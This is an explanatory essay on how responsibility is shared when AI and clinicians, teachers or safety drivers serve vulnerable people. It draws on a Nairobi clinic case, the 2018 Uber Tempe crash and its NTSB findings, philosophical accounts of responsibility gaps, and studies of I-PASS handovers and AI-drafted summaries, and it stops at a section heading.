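# Who is responsible when an AI and a professional jointly serve a child or a patient

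## How an AI and a professional share the care of one person

Clinics, hospitals, schools and tutoring services use AI to check records, draft advice, sort cases by urgency and watch for signs of danger, usually with a clinician, teacher or tutor involved. When something goes wrong, at least two parties have contributed, and often more, including the employer that bought the software, the company that built it and a regulator that may have approved it. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers have tried to work out how to divide responsibility among them. The problem is more serious when the person receiving care is a small child or a seriously ill adult, who is unlikely to spot the mistake.

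A mother brought her 17-month-old child to a clinic in Nairobi. The child had vomited the day before and now had watery diarrhoea. A microscope test of the stool found no parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and planned rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, a drug that kills certain bacteria and parasites. An AI that alerts the clinic's staff to likely errors then showed a red warning that nothing in the notes pointed to an infection that metronidazole treats. The clinician deleted the drug, kept the rest of the plan and told the mother to go on breastfeeding. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) reproduce the notes in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. They work for the clinic network, Penda Health, and for OpenAI, whose model checked the notes. They chose the case to show the tool at work, so it serves here only to illustrate how an AI and a clinician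 can share a patient's care.

The child in this visit is a vulnerable person, someone whose age, illness or dependence leaves them little chance to detect, refuse or contest a mistake in their care or teaching. The clinician is the responsible professional, the trained person with a duty of care to the patient or pupil. The red warning was a flag, meaning that the AI pointed out a possible problem and left the decision to the clinician. The warning came from a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise notes or write advice in ordinary language, but because it produces likely text, its fluent answers can be wrong.

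### Four meanings of "responsible"

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* uses the story to show the word's different meanings. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He insisted that the winter storms were responsible for the wreck, meaning that they caused it. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths.

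*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list of the senses of responsibility to software. It assumes soundness of mind, which Hart counted as a separate sense, and separates moral blame from legal liability.

| Sense | What has to be true | Who could bear it in the Nairobi visit |
|---|---|---|
| Having the task | A job, a moral duty or a legal duty comes with the role | The clinician, who treats the child; the clinic, which trains staff and chooses the software; the AI, which has the job of checking notes but no duty |
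| Causing the outcome | The act or omission was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring the outcome about | Any of them, the AI included |
| Being open to blame | The party helped cause the harm, could have done otherwise, could have foreseen it, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care | People and institutions only |
| Being liable | For negligence: the party owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a harm of the kind the duty covers | People and institutions only |

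The AI is absent from the lower half of the table because, in Porter and colleagues' view, it cannot choose to act differently. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* reaches the same conclusion from medical ethics, arguing that a clinician cannot transfer accountability to a tool that cannot make moral choices. Philosophers could still change their minds about this. The legal reason for excluding the AI is more settled for now, since no legal system treats an AI as a person.

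In a slightly different case, someone could be responsible in one sense but not in another. If the child did have an amoebic infection, the laboratory missed it, and the clinician dropped the metronidazole because of the flag, then the test result, the flag and the clinician's decision would each be a cause of the longer illness. The clinician would still be responsible for treating the child. But a clinician with a negative test and no other sign of infection could hardly have foreseen the harm, so blame seems out of place, and a negligence claim would probably fail for much the same reason. If whoever wrote the AI's instructions had also told it to flag metronidazole in every case of diarrhoea, whether or not there was an infection, a good part of the blame would fall on that person, even though they never met the child.

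Being accountable is different from being liable, though people often swap the two words. An accountable person must explain a decision and face its consequences. A liable person must by law pay compensation or a penalty for harm. The clinician in the amoeba example owes the mother an explanation even if no court would order a payment.

Who ends up paying depends heavily on what a claimant can prove. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, go through the candidates under the law of England and Wales. Suing the clinician for negligence takes the least evidence. The employer then pays, under a rule called vicarious liability, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. The hospital may also answer for failings of its own, such as poor training on the software. To win against the developer, the patient has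 to identify and prove a defect inside an opaque system, under a 1987 statute that does not appear to cover software supplied without hardware. A claim against a regulator would first have to show that the regulator owed this particular patient a duty of care, which is harder still. So liability tends to pool with the clinician, who had the least say in how the system works. (Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a Bradford hospital trust, lists himself in the paper's conflict-of-interest statement as "a potential liability sink".)

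*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, finds it unclear who in the United States should set the rules, validate the models and pay for harm. It points out that a physician could cite recent guidance addressed to hospitals to argue that the hospital is responsible.

Blame, like liability, can concentrate on one party. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A responsibility gap, by contrast, is a harm for which no person seems to have had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the possibility that clinicians who share a decision with many other parties feel less answerable for it and check less carefully.

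One proposed remedy is meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who understands both the system and their own role. The Nairobi clinician could read the reason for the flag and reject it, which partly meets this standard. A clinician who also knew when such flags tend to be wrong would meet it more fully.

### Four ways to divide the work

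In Nairobi, the AI checked the clinician's work. The clinician made a full plan first, and the AI interrupted only when it found a serious concern. If the software had failed that day, the child would still have had a complete consultation. However, the AI had only the notes, so it could not consider anything the mother said that the clinician did not type.

In other cases, the AI drafts a decision and a human approves it. Lawton and colleagues give the example of a diabetes system that reads a patient's electronic record and recommends starting insulin. The clinician talks to the patient, then accepts the recommendation or replaces it. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses the need for explicit approval to separate advisory software from assistive software. Software that recommends a treatment is advisory because a clinician must approve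 or reject its advice before anything happens, while software that marks up an X-ray is assistive.

An AI system has a human in the loop when a person must review or approve its output before it takes effect. BMJ Future Health (2026) traces the idea to engineering and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend it for clinical AI. Nicholson Price, a law professor, explained it to Michigan Law with a photograph of a patient's arm. A human is in the loop if the AI marks a lesion on the arm as suspicious and a dermatologist confirms it, but not if the AI diagnoses the lesion as precancerous and its diagnosis is final.

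The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify what the human is for. Price distinguishes checking the result for accuracy from explaining it kindly to the patient, and someone hired for one may be useless at the other. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* asks whether the physician really supervises the output or only lends an institution's good name to an automated process. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) argues that the old idea of the physician as the final bearer of responsibility no longer fits how medicine works. Lawton and colleagues would change what the AI produces. Their alternative predicts what would follow from each treatment without recommending one, so that the clinician and patient still have a decision to make together.

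Another option is to let the AI make decisions but defer the hard cases, which means passing them to a human. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one such system, CoDoC, in which one program reads a medical image and gives a confidence score, and a second program uses that score to decide whether to accept the reading or send the image to a clinician.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, set out the general logic. During training, the part of the system that routes cases learns where the AI tends to be right and where human experts do. It then aims for the lowest expected cost overall, counting both mistakes and the price of using an expert. Put simply, a case goes to the human when

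expected cost of the AI's errors > expected cost of the human's errors + cost of the human's time.

"Hard" therefore means harder for the AI than for the available human. An uncomfortable consequence is that a case both would probably get wrong can stay with the AI, because handing it over has a downside and no benefit. Sun and colleagues also let the system send the expert a case with or without its own suggestion, since a suggestion does not always help.

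In the last arrangement, the AI monitors scans and alerts someone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes software that checks head scans as they arrive in a radiology department, raises an alert for a suspected bleed and moves that patient up the queue. The radiologist still interprets every scan and signs every report. But the AI affects which scans the radiologist reads first, so a patient whose bleed it misses may wait longer.

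Real services mix these arrangements. In breast screening, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes designs in which the AI replaces one of two radiologists and a human settles disagreements, others in which it only marks its findings on the image, and others in which it clears the lowest-risk images without a human reading them. Some designs also automatically recall the women whose images score highest. The same hospital department could use any of these designs, and its choice would change who had the task.

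Most of the arrangements depend on someone passing a case along properly. An AI or a nurse can escalate a case, which means sending it to someone with more authority or skill, usually with a time limit. A handover transfers both information and responsibility for a person from one party to another, as when doctors change shifts. Deferring alone is not a handover, because the AI may have given up the case without any human knowing that they now have it. *What's my role?* (2024) lists three ways for a task to go wrong: nobody has it, two people have it, or the person who has it does not know. An alert sent to a shared inbox at a weekend could lead to any of these.

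### Missed problems and false alarms

Korom and colleagues describe a second case, a vomiting child of two and a half. A blood test showed anaemia, but the clinician diagnosed tonsillitis and did not mention the anaemia. The AI flagged it, and the clinician added iron deficiency to the diagnosis. Without the flag, this would have been a missed problem, meaning that something was wrong and there was no warning. A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong. It may waste only a few seconds, but it can directly harm the child if the professional believes it and withdraws a drug the child needs.

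If designers lower the AI's threshold for issuing a warning, it will usually catch more problems but also issue more needless warnings. Where they should set the threshold depends on who will read the warnings.

The two habits that matter most in a professional reading an AI's output are automation bias and alert fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have led to doubt. Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring warnings after many have proved needless. Both predate language models. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had long documented automation bias in aviation. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, describes alert fatigue in clinicians who use computerised ordering systems and end up ignoring critical alerts along with trivial ones. The same person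 can have both habits, dismissing warnings unread and taking a green tick as proof that all is well.

### What vulnerability changes

An adult in good health can act as a last check on a professional by asking why they need an antibiotic, looking it up, or going elsewhere. Without that check, no one is left to catch an error that both the AI and the professional miss.

One difficulty is noticing a mistake. The mother in Nairobi could report the diarrhoea accurately, but judging whether metronidazole was the right drug takes training. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) uses this gap in expertise to explain why the law makes a physician a fiduciary, someone who must act in the patient's interests rather than their own, and why parents and guardians owe a similar duty to children. Refusing is even harder. A toddler cannot decline a syrup, and a pupil can seldom opt out of the software a school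 has chosen. Even an adult patient may be too frightened or confused to object, or may accept advice because they need the treatment.

A parent or guardian is supposed to notice and refuse on the child's behalf. In Nairobi the mother was in the room. But when a child types a question to an AI tutor in class, or sends a message that sets off an alert at a school, the parent isn't there and finds out later only if someone tells them.

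Who counts as vulnerable is debatable. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) draws on feminist ethics to argue that everyone is vulnerable, because everyone depends on others, and that vulnerability arises in particular relationships as well as in bodies. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) lists groups at heightened risk, including children, older adults and people in a mental-health crisis, and adds that grief, fatigue or money trouble can temporarily put anyone among them. Both points seem right, but a duty owed equally to everyone doesn't help a clinic decide whose case needs a second look. For assigning responsibility, it is more useful to ask whether this particular person could have caught the mistake or said no to it at the time.

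If a child or patient can't object for themselves, someone else has to do it for them, which is why *ComBodied Agents* asks for reliable escalation in medical and mental-health uses. It also warns against paternalism. A fifteen-year-old may have good reasons for not wanting a parent to see what they wrote, and always alerting the parent would protect some children but put others at risk.

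## The 2018 Tempe self-driving crash and the blame placed on a human supervisor

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her as a safety driver, to watch the road while the software drove and take over in an emergency. She had less control than a clinician who signs off a prescription, because she could interrupt the software but did not approve its actions in advance.

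The Tempe crash is one of the best-documented accidents involving an AI and a human supervisor, though it did not involve a patient or pupil. Like many patients, Herzberg had no say in how the software worked or who was watching it.

### The last six seconds

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

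| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her | Looked down, as she had for about half a second |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed she was standing still | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Assumed she was standing still or moving along the next lane | Looked down |
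| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Made the same two assumptions, one after the other | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Dropped the steering plan and began a one-second hold on braking | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Watched the road |
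| 0.02 | No new classification | Gave up control | Turned the wheel |

The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet away, and 39 mph when it hit her. The main problem was predicting her path, not detecting her. The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from where objects of that type usually head. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her past positions, which were the best evidence that she was walking across the road. Labelling her correctly would have helped only if the label had then stayed the same, letting the software use her past positions, because Uber's engineers had not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's instructors trained the safety drivers for such crossings, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

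Uber designed the one-second hold to stop the car from braking violently at things that weren't there. If avoiding a collision called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking, the software waited a second without alerting the driver. In that time it could recheck the hazard, or the driver could take over. After the hold, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though braking harder would lower the speed of impact and give the person hit a better chance of living. In the Tempe crash, the car travelled about 19 metres during the hold.

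Uber cut the false alarms and counted on Vasquez to catch whatever the software missed.

She was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test system, but its records show no such activity. A streaming account in her name played a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where she later hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided her or hit her more slowly.

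### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo had a factory-fitted system that could recognise pedestrians and brake for them. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, re-created the crash with a dummy and got similar results. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on.

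Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one in the autumn of 2017. Before then, one employee watched the road and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. A new tablet made the recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training in the recording job.

The remaining check on drivers was their managers, who seldom looked at the in-car driver footage unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers using their phones, fired nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.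 Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing, so no official had reviewed these arrangements either.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against inattention; Arizona's lax supervision; and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine. The NTSB does not assign blame, so the order of these causes is not a ranking of blame. US law also bars its reports from evidence in civil claims for damages.

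### One prosecution

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison, according to the local television station ABC15. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Under the plea deal, the offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

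Uber faced no criminal charge. Prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County handled the case because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once run a public safety campaign with Uber. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. Her letter came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's supervision, and without her reasons we cannot tell how much of that evidence she had considered.

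Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. Uber also laid Vasquez off. But only Vasquez was prosecuted over the death, not the people who had removed her colleague and switched off the Volvo's automatic braking.

### Why people supervise automation badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described Vasquez's kind of job 35 years before the crash, writing mainly about factories and power plants. She observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that no one has worked out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine, even though they are considered less reliable than it is.

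Bainbridge pointed to laboratory studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this monitoring, and asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Making operators write down readings doesn't fix the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

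Taking over is also hard, because someone who has only been watching lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Someone who has only been watching must act on very little information in an emergency, and their skills may have faded from disuse. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get so little practice.

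The half-hour limit excuses Vasquez less than it seems to. Her phone was streaming before the car reached a public road, so she had hardly been worn down by watching an empty street. The NTSB put more weight on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it seldom fails. This is closely related to the automation bias that doctors show. Vasquez had completed that route 73 times with the software driving, and each uneventful lap would have made watching the road feel less necessary. But boredom alone does not explain why she put on a television show when company rules forbade using a phone.

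Engineers measure takeover time from the car's request that the driver take over to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, cites data on 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with each manufacturer's average falling between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* puts the average reaction time at about 2.72 seconds. The same researchers tested two cars on real roads. When a car drifted out of its lane, the warning came only about half a second before it crossed the line.

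*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* notes that some alert designs made drivers respond faster but less well, and that drivers need more time after responding to regain steady control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) likewise warns that takeover time depends heavily on conditions and does not by itself show that a takeover was safe.

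In Tempe, the software gave no useful takeover request, since its alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the same trip, it had sounded a routine alert that it was about to disengage, and Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later, roughly as fast as researchers would expect. Before the crash, she had no such alert and had to notice the problem herself, but she wasn't looking. Three seconds would still have been too slow for the Volvo's own collision warning, which sounded 2.5 seconds before impact in the simulation, so only the automatic brakes could have made up for a driver who was looking away.

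### A moral crumple zone?

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a crumple zone that instead protects the technology at the operator's expense. Her main examples are the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Operators made real mistakes in both, but the control room at Three Mile Island had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and neither pilot in the Airbus could feel what the other was doing with the controls. News coverage still focused on the operators' errors rather than the designers'.

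Elish applied the idea to Tempe before the NTSB had finished its investigation. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. American television repeatedly showed videos of the driver's face and the road ahead, but there was no similar footage of Uber deciding that one employee per car was enough.

The later evidence partly supports Elish. Vasquez had no control over the braking rule, the missing second employee or the disabled Volvo system. However, Elish defines the crumple zone by the operator's limited control, and Vasquez had more control than the Air France pilots did. She could have put the phone away, and the car would have given her control when she touched the brake. Blaming her for using the phone seems fair. But it seems unfair that only she was prosecuted, because her employer had good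 reason to expect that some drivers would do the same.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised almost the opposite worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), that no one can be blamed. He argues, roughly, that we hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. A machine that learns can change its own rules of behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do. The gap is that no one can be held responsible for the resulting harms.

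Much of the Tempe crash doesn't fit this description. Uber's engineers, not a learning process, chose the one-second hold and the rule that discarded past positions whenever a label changed. The closest match is the misclassification, since perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would classify this particular woman with her bicycle as a vehicle. But anyone testing unfinished software should expect it to misclassify people sometimes, and the NTSB criticized Uber for not providing enough backup for when it did.

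Critics of Matthias make that point in general terms. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to design a technology and whom to hold responsible for it. Even if a company can't predict what its product will do, it can decide whether to release it, how closely to watch it and what to do when it fails. On this view, designers and employers can always be held answerable for those choices, and calling the outcome a gap excuses them too easily.

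I find no good reason in the Tempe record to reject that reply, but it does leave a practical problem.

Each of Uber's decisions had a sensible-sounding reason, such as radar interference or a simpler tablet, and different people probably made them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. An organisation can be plainly at fault even though no single employee did anything a prosecutor would recognise as a crime.

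### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets out the two conditions of meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain of design and use, but that person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system's effects.

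The car did badly on tracking. Everyone involved had a reason to avoid killing a pedestrian, but the software didn't respond when one was crossing the road. It responded better to Uber's wish to avoid needless hard braking. Vasquez could have compensated, since she could take control immediately by steering or braking. But this meant the car tracked the most important reason, to avoid killing a pedestrian, only while she was paying attention.

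The result for tracing is more mixed. Vasquez had passed Uber's training and knew that intervening was her job, and the NTSB judged that she understood how the system worked. Formally, then, the crash traces back to her. But understanding a job doesn't mean being able to do it hour after hour, and the NTSB's review of the research concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Tracing requires at least one person, so blaming Vasquez doesn't absolve the managers, who fit the condition at least as well. They could find out how the braking rule worked, had already caught 18 drivers on their phones, and had the power to put a second person back in the car.

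### From the car to the clinic and the classroom

A clinician usually has far more time than Vasquez did. The clinician in Nairobi could reread the notes and question the mother before deleting the metronidazole. Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial plants. If a process can safely run for several minutes while someone works out what is wrong, a human can handle the shutdown. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By this test, Uber should have relied on automatic braking rather than on Vasquez, but a clinic can sensibly let a person make the final decision on a prescription.

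However, a clinician's workload can leave too little time to check an AI's work. Suppose a doctor has two hours to approve 240 replies that an AI has drafted to patients. That is 30 seconds each, including the time to open the record. If the first 200 are fine, the doctor will probably read the rest less carefully, much as Vasquez stopped watching a road she had driven 73 times. A doctor who only approves drafts also lacks the feel for the case that comes from examining the patient. Bainbridge described the same problem in operators who have to take over from an automated system, though they have to act faster.

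Some emergencies in clinics and schools leave little time to respond, such as when a patient stops breathing or a pupil writes about suicide at night. An alert then needs to reach someone who is awake and knows they are responsible for handling it.

Employers can also repeat Uber's mistakes. A clinic that buys an AI to check prescriptions may decide that it no longer needs a pharmacist to check them, just as Uber decided that a better tablet could replace a colleague. It may log how quickly clinicians accept the AI's advice but never review the log. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. A clinic could similarly have a second clinician recheck a sample of approved drafts, especially those approved in a few seconds.

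Mistakes in care and teaching are often harder to see than a car crash. Elish describes the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so the operators gave another, and their only clue was patients' complaints of pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the software, and the operators escaped most of the blame. A pupil whose AI tutor explains fractions wrongly feels no pain and has no reason to complain. The teacher has days or weeks to correct the mistake but may never learn of it.

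## Hospital rules for handing over patients and for speaking up

Hospitals were working on two problems that also arose in the Tempe crash long before they bought any AI. When a doctor's shift ends, someone else has to take over patients they may never have met. A nurse or junior doctor who notices a danger has to get a more senior colleague to act on it, sometimes against that colleague's first judgment.

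### The I-PASS handover

I-PASS is a five-part script for handing over patients. Its developers tested it on children's wards, and AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* notes that many organisations now prefer it. In the table, a day doctor uses it to hand over Maya, an invented four-year-old with pneumonia, to the night doctor, Dr Reid.

| Part | What it covers | Maya's handover |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", who might get worse | Maya is a watcher |
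| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since and the treatment plan | Second day of antibiotics, on 1 litre of oxygen a minute |
| Action list | Tasks, each with a time and an owner | Dr Reid will examine her at 22:00 |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might go wrong and what to do then | If she tires or needs more oxygen, call Dr Okafor, the senior doctor on call |
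| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up the case, asks questions and repeats the main tasks | Dr Reid says all this back in his own words |

The day doctor does the talking in the first four parts, and Dr Reid could nod along without taking anything in. If he then wrongly says in his summary that he will examine Maya at midnight, the day doctor can correct him. His summary also shows that he knows she is now his patient. Under the rule in AHRQ's *Tool: Handoff*, the person handing over stays accountable until the other acknowledges and accepts the transfer. AHRQ considers this step particularly important for electronic handovers, because the sender can't assume that anyone has read the message. An AI could write the first four parts, but after they were sent to Dr Reid's inbox, the day doctor would still be accountable for Maya until Dr Reid acknowledged and accepted the transfer.

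*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) compared error rates at nine North American paediatric training programmes in the six months before and after they adopted the I-PASS handover programme. The junior doctors also had a workshop, role play and feedback from seniors who watched them hand over patients. A research nurse at each hospital searched records and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors then judged each incident without knowing which period it came from.

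Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100, or about one event fewer for every 70 admissions. Receivers gave spoken summaries more often at all nine hospitals, and handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

A before-and-after study can't rule out that something else improved in the meantime. Starmer and colleagues compared the same months of the year and introduced the changes at different times in different hospitals, which makes that less likely. Harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, so the children had probably not just become easier to treat. But error rates did not fall significantly at three hospitals, and they rose at two of those. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, barely changed. The hospitals also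 brought in the script, the training and a publicity campaign together, so nobody can tell how much the spoken summary contributed.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that I-PASS improves the handover itself. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, checked 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months. Readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly.

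AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of research up to mid-2024, found only two randomised trials of I-PASS, both in intensive care. Units switched to I-PASS on randomly assigned dates, so researchers could compare them with units that had not yet switched. Neither trial found a significant effect on patients' outcomes, and almost all the evidence of clinical benefit came from the programme's developers. However, the outside studies often measured outcomes such as length of stay, which a better handover might hardly affect. AHRQ concluded, with moderate certainty, that I-PASS probably helps patients. This conclusion seems fair, but it is weaker than the 2014 figures alone suggest.

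### When an AI writes the handover

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), Genes, Simon and colleagues had GPT-4 write I-PASS summaries for 50 patients moving from an emergency department to a ward. The emergency clinicians gave the summaries a median score of 4 out of 5 but raised safety concerns about three of them. Six comments mentioned medicines, laboratory results or other essentials missing from the summaries, and eight disputed the AI's account of the patient's stability, vital signs or tests. If an AI labelled Maya "stable" instead of "watcher", Dr Reid might see her after the other patients.

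Omissions seem to be more common than inventions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records, and they reported missing or confusing information more often than made-up facts. Still, one summary turned a patient's moderate heart-valve disease into severe disease. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences from AI clinical notes, which found an omission rate of 3.45 percent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent. (A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the source.) If hallucinations were spread independently, a 20-sentence note would contain at least one about a quarter of the time:

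1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20 ≈ 0.26

Some errors are about what has already happened. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* covers AI summaries of phone calls about moving heart-attack patients between hospitals. Several times, the AI recorded a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. A receiving doctor who trusted such a summary might withhold a dose the patient still needed. The AI also put events in the wrong order in two of 31 summaries.

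People make these mistakes too. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians compared summaries for 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. The AI's summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 in the doctors'. The reviewers liked the two about equally and rated the potential for harm as low in both, though higher for the AI's.

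Several of these studies used models from 2024. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't include something nobody entered in the record, such as a father's remark that his daughter is breathing the way she did before her last stay in intensive care. A more recent Stanford pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Physicians there used the AI's text in 57 percent of 384 discharges. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) lists missing details as the main concern.

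An error can also persist after the shift ends. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added AI-generated notes to older hospital records. Tentative diagnoses that the records did not support passed into later AI summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. A "possible asthma" in Maya's evening note could reappear the next morning and look like a second opinion.

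The usual safeguard is to have the outgoing nurse or doctor check the AI's draft. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers three hospitals in Taiwan where nurses had to confirm every draft. The average time per patient fell from roughly four minutes to about two. Nurses edited between 51 and 86 percent of drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Chen and colleagues did not measure what the nurses corrected, so these figures don't show whether the edits fixed serious errors or whether nurses read the drafts they left unchanged. A pilot at NYU Langone Health gives some reason to worry about unread drafts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that junior doctors changed less of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, even though senior reviewers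 found more errors in the AI's.

Another approach is to track where each fact came from. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, built a system that compares computer records with the outgoing worker's report, marks conflicts and then writes the handover. In 13 simulated non-medical tasks, its reports contained much less misinformation than a language model's summaries of the same two sources. The workers' reports were often wrong about the current state of the task, but they included advice and warnings that no log contained. For Maya, this suggests having the AI fill in her readings and the day doctor write the contingency plan.

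### Telling a senior doctor that they are wrong

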